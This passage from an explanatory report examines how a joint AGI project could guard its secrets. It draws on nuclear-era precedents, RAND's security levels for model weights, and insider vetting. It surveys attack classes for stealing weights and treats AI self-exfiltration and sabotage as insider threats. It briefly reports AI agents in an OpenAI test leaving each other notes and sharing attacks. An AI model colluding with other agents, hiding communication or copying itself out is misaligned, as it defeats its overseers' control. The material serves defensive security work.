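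The government's wartime research committee then adopted compartmentalisation, a rule that people may learn only what they need for their own task. The committee apparently wanted to convince the armed forces that civilian scientists could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, enforced the rule strictly. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, J. Robert Oppenheimer sought a compromise between Groves's policy and the free exchange that most scientists wanted, as a memo in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* shows.

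Compartmentalisation slowed the work. The navy had a pilot plant for enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, and Groves knew about it by December 1942, but his project didn't adopt the method until 1944. Szilard testified that at least two scientists had to break the rules before Oppenheimer could recommend it. An army representative later estimated that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Szilard was a hostile witness, but the research committee's own secretary also thought compartmentalisation had probably gone too far.

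The Manhattan Project still had small leaks, mostly through careless talk. Investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In 1943 they looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Oppenheimer said in 1945 that every physicist in the country had probably known for a year what Los Alamos was doing.

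### The spies at Los Alamos

Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he saw the Soviet Union as the enemy, and that he ran the Manhattan Project on that basis. The secrecy failed against this main target, which in August 1949 tested a bomb similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, credits three spies there with making this possible: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. Documents declassified by 2019 revealed a fourth, Oscar Seborer.

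Officials did not know this at the time. The project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from leaking (Aftergood, 2014).

Sharing the Manhattan Project with Britain made it less secure. The historian John Earl Haynes says in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that, for a couple of years, the Soviets learned about the project mainly from sources in the British programme. Klaus Fuchs was already a Soviet spy when he came to Los Alamos with the British mission, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He worked on implosion, the method used to set off the plutonium bomb, and gave the Soviets sketches of the weapon.

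But the other three spies were American. Keeping out the British would have stopped Fuchs, probably the most valuable of the four, but left the Soviet Union with three sources inside the laboratory. Background checks didn't stop them either. Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist the laboratory had recruited, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The security officers did object to Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but Groves overruled them. He recalled, in Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that they "could not and would not clear him".

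Spies in the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union time and money, but it would have built a bomb eventually without them, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*. Secrecy worked better against Germany, which never came close to building a bomb.

### How the United States cut off Britain

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both sides decided to end it. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum that promised "full and effective cooperation". According to Arneson's State Department memo, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Britain then wanted help building reactors to produce plutonium. Truman replied that he had meant to share only basic science and that nobody had told him the promise covered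 plants. American officials also worried about putting such reactors in Britain because it was so exposed to attack. Talks in the joint committee broke down in the spring of 1946.

Congress then made the break much harder to repair with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act also created "restricted data", a category that covered almost everything about making nuclear weapons and their materials. The FBI had to investigate anyone who wanted access before they could see it. Passing such data to a foreign country with intent to injure the United States carried a maximum penalty of death.

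International arrangements overrode the Act only if they were made after it became law, so Britain's earlier agreements didn't qualify. Those agreements were also secret. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted on the Act, and Britain didn't publish the text until 1954.

Britain still had uranium. A July 1946 deal split new ore equally between it and the United States, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947, and an agreement in January 1948 gave it most of the ore. In return, Britain received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. The new agreement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of atomic weapons.

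Congress loosened the ban slightly with *Public Law 235* (1951), and the United States and Britain resumed full cooperation on nuclear weapons in 1958. By then Britain had built atomic and hydrogen bombs on its own. The U.S. Code still bans sharing restricted data with other countries unless an exception applies.

A small partner in an AGI project could easily end up in Britain's position. British knowledge was valuable to the Americans in 1943, but by 1946 they had most of it and no longer needed to give anything in return. They did still need more uranium every year. A partner that contributes researchers could lose influence as Britain did, because the project keeps their ideas after they go home. Chipmaking equipment is more like uranium, because the project would need continuing supplies. Partners would also need their rights written into a public treaty and the leading state's own law.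 Britain relied on a private promise between two leaders, which didn't survive a change of president and a Congress that hadn't been told about it.

### CERN's ban on secrets

CERN's founders avoided most of these problems by choosing research that nobody needed to hide. Under their 1953 convention, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available (British treaty text, FCDO, 1960). The same words appear in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* as amended in 1971, and in the version that Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2025), printed before the country became a full member.

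These rules made it easier to bring different countries together, because none of them had to trust the others with a secret. West Germany was a founding member of CERN less than ten years after the Second World War, alongside neutral Sweden and Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia. Countries can still lose access to the laboratory. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, although Russian physicists can still read its results.

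An AGI project couldn't safely follow the same rules. Publishing its results would give its methods, and perhaps its weights, to everyone, including the governments and terrorists its members feared most. Its members could promise not to do military work, but the AGI they built could still design weapons and plan attacks. The promise would therefore have to cover how people used the AI, which is much harder to check than what a physics laboratory studies.

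CERN is a better model for a joint institute that does only safety research and publishes it. It shows that countries can pay for a shared laboratory for 70 years and let scientists of many nationalities run it together. But it has never had to protect a dangerous technology, so its success is weak evidence that a joint AGI project could do so.

### Intelsat's temporary agreement

Intelsat resembles a joint AGI project more closely, because it built a commercially valuable technology in which the United States had a large lead. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains why the United States chose to share. It could have built a satellite network alone, but it committed to working with other countries before consulting them. It wanted to win a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space, gain influence in developing countries, and stop the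 telephone company AT&T from building a private network that would mostly serve rich countries.

Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to represent the United States and manage the system. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed a temporary agreement that based each member's votes on its expected use of the system. Hadshar puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent and says it could never fall below 50.5 percent, because new members could hold at most 17 percent of the votes and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. But a 17 percent reduction would take 60.1 percent down to 49.9 percent. The agreement's annex lists 61 percent for the United States, which the same reduction would take to 50.6 percent.

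The United States couldn't decide everything alone with this majority. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could block these decisions if they voted together. But for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, which was exactly what the other three allies had. Europe could therefore delay a launch by itself, but it needed at least one of the three to join it to stop one for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

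Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Negotiations on a permanent agreement ran from 1969 to 1971, and it came into force in 1973. The agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent, gradually took management away from COMSAT and gave every country one vote in a new assembly. Members could also set up regional satellite systems under certain conditions. Competition from these systems and fibre-optic cables later made Intelsat less important, and its members privatised it in 2001.

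As lessons for AGI, Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that a small group of allies can reach agreement in about two years if they leave the hardest questions for later, and that weighted voting can keep the leading state in charge while giving its partners some influence. They also conclude that a joint project can change which technology gets built. For example, the American government preferred high-altitude satellites that could serve poor countries with simple ground stations, while AT&T was working on a different system.

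The temporary agreement is the hardest part to copy. The United States accepted it partly because it expected its technological lead to shrink, so it used its early influence to choose the satellites and gave up control later. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. An AGI project's lead might grow, and its members could use the AI at home without other countries' permission. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects to become more dominant. A promise to renegotiate after AGI arrives could be worth very little, so the partners would need the important protections from the start.

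Intelsat also had an easier security problem than an AGI project would. Members received free access to its inventions and technical data, while national armed forces built separate classified satellites. Even so, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military systems. An AGI project couldn't separate civilian and military technology as easily, because the same model could be used for both purposes.

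### Urenco and the weak link

Urenco shows that several states can share a secret and dangerous technology for decades. It uses gas centrifuges, which spin uranium at high speed to separate its isotopes. They can make fuel for power stations or, with more enrichment, material for bombs. Bannink, a researcher at an anti-nuclear documentation centre, records that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, agreeing to develop the centrifuges together.

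The three governments oversaw the classified work through a joint committee. The company had plants in all three countries and opened another in New Mexico in 2010, and by the end of 2012 it supplied nearly 30 percent of the world market, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

But the partnership also led to one of the most damaging leaks of the nuclear age. In May 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took a job at FDO, a technical consulting firm in Amsterdam. FDO belonged to a contractor for Urenco's Dutch partner, according to a history of the affair published by Simon & Schuster. Although Khan didn't work for Urenco itself, his job gave him access to centrifuge designs, including German ones that he helped to translate. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and built up its enrichment programme.

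Investigators disagreed about how much Khan took. The Dutch government's published report found no conclusive proof that he had deliberately stolen secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained the technology through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, an archive on nuclear energy in the Netherlands. Secret findings from 1979 went further, concluding that he could have collected everything FDO knew about centrifuges, including modern designs, as Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) reports from a Dutch radio investigation. The government had kept these findings from parliament for 25 years.

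The Dutch may also have taken too long to tell the other partners about the breaches. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why they had taken four years to tell Britain, according to Hansard (1980). Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, answered that a Dutch report covered how well officials had understood Khan's activities, but that she had received it in confidence and couldn't discuss it.

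A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for writing two letters that asked a former colleague for technical details. An appeals court acquitted him on a technicality, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. By then he was already beyond the reach of Dutch law. He later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Libya began buying it in 1997, and its first centrifuges resembled Urenco's earliest model, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*.

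A national centrifuge programme could have hired the same contractor, so Khan's case doesn't prove that joint projects are less secure than national ones. But sharing meant that a mistake in one country exposed the secrets of all three. Britain and Germany could lose their designs in Amsterdam however well they guarded their own plants. Partners in an AGI project would face the same problem with every company that maintained the chips, wrote the software or had a copy of the weights. They would need the right to check each other's contractors, and a rule requiring everyone to report suspected leaks quickly, even embarrassing ones.

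### Where the analogies fail

Governments began all four projects in a much stronger position than they have in AI. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post argues that the American government owned the bomb programme in the 1940s and hired companies to work on it, whereas it now depends on technology firms. The 1946 Act made all fissionable material government property and promised to compensate private owners, but there was hardly anything to buy. Taking over AI would mean compensating the owners of some of the world's most valuable companies.

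Private money also makes AI harder to stop. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) argues that financial speculation sets today's AI race apart from the Manhattan Project. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock-market crash. A government that paused AI development might face angry investors and falling pensions as well as worried military leaders.

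Commercial use creates a security problem that the Manhattan Project didn't have. The project had one customer and could keep its product under guard, whereas AI companies sell access to theirs. Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful as a warning about one-person control, but points out that a president who launches a missile causes the damage directly, while a company that releases a model may cause none until other people misuse it. Somebody therefore has to watch what customers do after a release, even if the decision to release is strictly controlled.

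The most important difference between nuclear and AGI projects is that stolen model weights could be put to use sooner than stolen bomb designs. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told The Christian Science Monitor that the hard part of making a bomb is getting the material, not learning a secret. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets still needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a weapon. Khan's designs likewise saved Pakistan years of research, but it still had to build and run thousands of centrifuges. Stolen weights need only chips to run on, so one spy could probably do more damage to an AGI project than the nuclear cases suggest.

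Secrecy may protect a lead in AI for less time than it protected the American lead in nuclear weapons, even if nobody steals anything. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years despite four spies at Los Alamos, whereas Chinese AI companies are only months behind American ones. A project that spent years building a perfectly secure site might finish after its secrets had stopped mattering.

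Nuclear history may be a better guide to politics than to technology. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Britain's experience supports them on one point, which is that an international agreement on a dangerous technology is unlikely to last if the leading state's legislature has never accepted it.

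## How well must model weights be protected?

How well model weights must be protected depends on who wants to steal them. A company can keep out criminals with careful but fairly ordinary security. Stopping the most capable intelligence agencies, if they made a full effort, would take defences that no AI company is known to have. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, discussed earlier, sets out a five-level scale that ranks security by the attackers it can stop. Lead author Sella Nevo and his colleagues based the scale largely on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

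### Five levels of attacker

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Scale of a typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
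| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much priority a state gives to stealing the model. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year on the SL4 scale, but only a handful on the SL5 scale. The budgets also understate the threat from states, because an agency that has already paid for its tools and access can reuse them cheaply.

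No level offers complete safety. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations. RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 defences would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

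RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine classes. An attacker could:

- exploit software flaws to run unauthorised code
- steal or guess passwords
- break the system that controls access
- go around the defences, for example by finding a less secure copy
- exploit flaws in AI software, or reconstruct a model from its answers
- tap communication lines, or reach machines that aren't connected to the internet
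- enter a building, by stealth or by force
- tamper with a supplier's equipment or software
- bribe, blackmail or plant an employee

Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods, and failing to defend against just one can be enough for an attack to succeed. The theft of data from LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began on an employee's home computer. The intruder exploited a flaw in a media program that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

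### The main defences

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. At SL3, a developer stores its weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make copies of their own. RAND would let only 20 people make authorised full copies, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each one.

Most staff can use the weights without reading them. They can query a model by sending text and receiving text back, and researchers can do some kinds of further training through similarly narrow interfaces. Reviewers have to consider how a thief might misuse each interface. For example, a thief could copy all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight at a time. At SL4, outside requests go through special hardware that can't run arbitrary programs.

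At SL5, the developer trains and studies the model on a network with no connection to the outside world. Customers couldn't reach such a network, so RAND proposes a tamper-proof device for commercial use, similar to the hardware security modules that protect cryptographic keys. It would hold the weights and answer queries but have no way to output the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of nobody who had built such a device for AI. Isolation isn't foolproof. Spies have got into isolated networks before, and researchers have extracted data from isolated computers through radio signals and sound.

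Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, though it wasn't yet ready for everyday use on AI chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on a separate processor for some of their protection, and chipmakers' security claims didn't cover attackers who could physically tamper with the hardware. A thief might also leak data by combining several operations that the system allows individually. New chip features take years to develop, so AI companies need to ask for them early.

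Other defences become stricter from level to level:

| Defence | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | As secure as the developer itself | Auditors check the code in all hardware | Only the developer itself or extremely trusted sources |
| Buildings | At least two locked doors or checkpoints | Guards on every route; no phones near the weights | Several armed guards; nobody works alone |
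| Testing | An elite outside team with staff logins and access to the code | Outside testers who have dealt with foreign intelligence services | The developer's own team also hunts for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

Each independent layer of security should hold even if all the others fail. SL4 also includes an isolation test. The developer puts software inside the protected system that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet, and the system fails the test if the software ever succeeds.

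Supply-chain checks matter because someone who alters a chip in the factory may be able to bypass every other defence. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them and to inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. They also treat training data as part of the supply chain, since an attacker could plant text in it that changes how a model behaves. Nobody can yet reliably detect such text if a skilled attacker wrote it.

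### Who would have to work behind the fence

Nevo expects SL5's strictest rules to affect only small groups, because most work at an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), he called the idea of moving a whole company into a bunker "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". A project would need SL5 only if it was so important that it had to withstand a top-priority state operation.

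The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would affect more people. It puts the weights in small "weight enclaves", each inside one building. These enclaves are part of a larger isolated network where researchers develop and test models. The larger network could extend to an office in San Francisco, but that office would have to follow government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding against electronic eavesdropping where needed. The standard affects more people mostly because it protects research ideas and software as well as weights. A project that wanted to protect only its weights could keep most of its offices much as they are.

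### Copying a two-terabyte model

One easily understood defence is to limit how fast data can leave a building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 4.4 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Models often work well with only four bits per weight, which would cut the file to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which are used for each query, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might still be dangerous. The last row of the table uses RAND's suggested limit for SL4, under which the data leaving in a year could total no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights.

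| Outbound limit | Full copy (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (0.5 TB) | A quarter of the four-bit copy (0.125 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 5 percent a year (about 25 kilobits per second) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, so a limit of one megabit per second is less safe than it looks. A limit built into the hardware, such as a cable that can't carry more, works even when nobody notices the theft.

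The same limit also restricts legitimate users. One megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text per second, which would be enough for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's SL4 limit would allow only about 700 tokens per second. A developer could serve more customers from many separately limited machines, but a thief who controlled several of them could take a different part of the model from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them an excellent defence that would barely affect normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

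An output limit also leaves several dangers:

- Someone could carry a storage drive out of the building.
- An intruder could misuse or sabotage the model where it is.
- A small secret could still get out quickly. Even at 25 kilobits per second, a megabyte of training code would take little more than five minutes.
- A competitor could learn from the answers that the model is supposed to give.

### What developers had in place by December 2026

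OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reached about the middle of the scale. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put both at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The rating came from two unnamed people who knew about the matter, but it fits Lisa Thiergart's estimate, in an undated talk called *Security*, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

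Anthropic has published more detail about its defences. It uses a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers don't correspond to RAND's. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The controls it had planned in October 2024 included temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, research tools that don't expose the weights, and fake weights to catch intruders.

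In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude protection against all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working for a state. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including senior researchers, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once AI can replace a leading laboratory's researchers, but doesn't commit to reaching SL4 by itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains why: if Anthropic accepted burdensome limits and its competitors didn't, it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

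SL4 may be too low for that stage. Anthropic wants the defences to work against attackers backed by leading states, and a state would surely make stealing an automated AI researcher a top priority. By RAND's definitions, defending against such an attempt calls for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues also cite the case of a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a main reason for building SL5. Anthropic does promise to fund "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and had begun two such projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

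### Work towards SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier laboratories, has been working on this since March 2025. A year later it published the first draft of a standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, which concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but some forecasters expect AGI before then.

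The draft mainly defends against people and states. It counts an AI that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as an insider threat, but has no defences designed specifically for this yet. The problem has already begun to appear. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how AI agents in a test of an unreleased model had left each other notes in an internal software repository and shared partly working attacks (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). An isolated network could stop such agents from sending the weights out, but the agents would already be inside it.

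Both RAND and the task force expect SL5 to require government help. Thiergart and colleagues point out that government contractors can obtain stronger encryption equipment and use a programme of trusted chip factories that isn't open to other companies. The team also doubts that private background checks can reliably find foreign agents. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

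The US government has also begun to ask for strict security during its reviews of models. Nolan reported that under the voluntary framework of August 2026, developers would hold a model in a high-security environment during its review, keep detailed records of who used it, and limit access even for their employees. If the government or a contractor receives a copy for testing, that copy must be protected too.

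### Known leaks and large copying campaigns

RAND counted two leaks. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither is known to have been a theft by a foreign government, but the public record is a poor guide to how often such thefts happen. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

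There is more public evidence of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The US agencies' warning of September 2026 described "industrial-scale" campaigns by six China-based companies against the models of four leading American developers (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok), according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

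A model's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers, is among the most useful material for distillation. In October 2026, the security firm Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's software that let researchers move this reasoning from one model to another. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw could have made distillation cheaper.

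The copier can be a paying customer. At SL3, a developer looks for suspicious patterns of questions, including patterns spread over many accounts, and blocks those accounts. But a careful copier can try to look like many ordinary customers. Distillation is less dangerous than theft in one respect, because the copier has to train its own model and may get only an imperfect imitation. A project that never let outsiders use its model would largely avoid the problem, but it would also give up the income and most of the public benefit.

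### Ideas that fit in a person's head

A rival can also catch up by learning how a developer trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who stole a year's worth of improvements could get nearly three times as much out of the same chips.

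A good idea may take only a few sentences to explain, so an output limit or a locked server room offers little protection. Employees can reveal an idea at a conference or over dinner, often by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which ideas could leak, and propose compartmentalisation as the main defence. At their two highest security levels, a developer might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. These rules would affect far more of the staff than rules for handling weights, and they could slow research, as similar rules did in the Manhattan Project.

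They suggest that a developer could choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. This seems sensible for a project that can't afford the highest level for both. The weights would usually take priority, because a thief who learns only a training method still has to pay for a training run.

### When open models are only months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer no longer has secret weights to protect. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese companies have released many of the best open-weight models, and that researchers say these are helping to close the gap with the United States. If an open model matches a secret one after six months, guarding the secret one has kept that level of ability from others for only six months.

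This weakens the case for spending heavily to protect an ordinary commercial model, particularly one that will soon be out of date. The case is stronger for an unreleased model that can do AI research. Its developer could use it to increase its lead, and a thief could use it to catch up and then build a better model. A few months might also be long enough to prepare defences against a dangerous new ability, such as finding software flaws. Security also protects against sabotage, which remains a threat even if an open model is almost as capable.

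### The cost in research speed

RAND expects SL4 and SL5 to reduce productivity much more than the lower levels. Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights. Popular AI software would probably fail a strict security review because it relies on so much outside code. At SL5, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a broken service.

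The draft SL5 standard would most disrupt training across several sites. Weight enclaves in different buildings couldn't share a direct network connection, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Developers now exchange data constantly when they train one model at several sites, so Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become impossible. A project with data centres in more than one country would have the same problem.

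Strict conditions could also drive researchers away. Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up if a project tried to send them to rural North Dakota. The loss would be especially serious if the start-up then built the same technology with weaker security.

The best reply is that good design can avoid much of this burden. If researchers have safe interfaces for most of their experiments, only a few of them need the isolated rooms. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought a cut that severe was unnecessary or impractical. RAND itself suggests that at SL3 up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights under an output limit, and up to 50 could have direct access inside an isolated network.

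This answer works better for routine experiments than for safety research, because some safety research involves examining the weights in detail. Unless safety researchers are among the people with access, protecting the model from theft might also make it harder to understand.

A developer can also reduce the burden of security by phasing it in. It could build shielded rooms and request safer chips now, while its staff continue to work normally, and impose the strictest rules only when a model becomes valuable enough for a state to make stealing it a top priority. This is risky because managers would have to recognise that moment and slow down their own research just when it was becoming most productive.

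## Who should be allowed to work on the most capable models?

Even when a developer limits copying and isolates its networks, some staff need access to a model's weights, and many more need to know how the developer trained it. Vetting means checking these people, before and during employment, for the risk that they will leak, steal or sabotage. AI agents with access to a developer's systems now count as insiders too and need their own limits and supervision.

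### Forms of vetting

Vetting ranges from a quick check of someone's CV to a government investigation of their whole adult life.

| Form | What it looks for | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Employment check | False qualifications, criminal convictions, sometimes debts | Usually days or a few weeks |
| Role-based access | Whether someone's job requires a particular file or system | Minutes per request, once the roles exist |
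| Continuous monitoring | Unusual downloads, logins, travel or outside work | As long as the person works there |
| Two-person approval | Sensitive actions that a second person would refuse | Minutes to hours per action |
| Government clearance | Crime, money trouble, foreign ties, dishonesty | Months, sometimes years |

An employment check can catch an applicant who has invented a degree, but a foreign agent with a real degree and a clean record will pass. Role-based access limits what a dishonest employee can reach, without anyone having to judge the employee's character, so it works best when few jobs require the most valuable material.

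Continuous monitoring raises an alarm when someone behaves unusually, for example by downloading a lot of files at night. AI researchers often have good reasons to do that, so analysts have to sort through many false alarms. Two-person approval forces a thief to deceive or recruit a colleague. It suits rare actions such as copying the weights, because staff who had to approve each other's requests all day would soon stop reading them.

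Investigators vetting an applicant for a security clearance examine criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives. Some applicants also take a polygraph (lie-detector) test. According to AI Frontiers, the standard government check can take months or years. US government figures for late 2024 show that the fastest 90 percent of top-secret cases took about eight months on average. A project that wanted to hire hundreds of people quickly would have to start their checks well in advance or give them less sensitive work while they waited.

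Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many spies security clearance keeps out, partly because people who are afraid of the check may never apply. The evidence on polygraphs is better but discouraging. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than it thought likely in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people would fail, nearly all of them innocent. Setting it so that only about 40 people failed would let eight of the spies pass. Any check for something as rare as spying has this problem, so a failed test is a better reason to investigate further than to dismiss someone.

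### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance in 2013 when, as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), he copied many classified documents and gave them to journalists. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats". It began to treat every employee as a possible risk. Two authorised people now have to approve decisions about sensitive data and other high-risk tasks. The agency also monitors staff for abnormal behaviour and uses independent audits to find breaches of the rules.

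These changes were hard to carry out. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2016 that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems. In the same year the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken secret files home for about two decades, including the first years after Snowden's leaks.

Monitoring worked better in 2017, when another contractor, Reality Winner, printed a secret report and mailed it to a news site. The agency's records showed that only six people had printed the document, and the FBI arrested her, but the site published the report two days later. The prospect of being caught may deter some leakers, but an arrest after a theft does little for an AI developer, because nobody can take back a stolen model. AI developers therefore need controls that stop a copy from leaving, such as two-person approval, more than the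 NSA does.

The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, according to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The order applies insider-risk requirements to government access to those models, so the officials who test a model need vetting as well as the people who built it.

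### Linwei Ding at Google

Google already had several of these controls when Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, stole trade secrets about its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes guards, badge readers, logs of file transfers and limits on who could open sensitive files. An alarm also alerted the security team if an employee's badge and computer appeared to be in different places. But Ding wrote software for those data centres, so he had legitimate access to confidential information about them.

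According to the indictment, he began copying text from confidential files in May 2022. He pasted it into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He uploaded more than 1,000 files in about a year. Less than a month after he began, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own Chinese company. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

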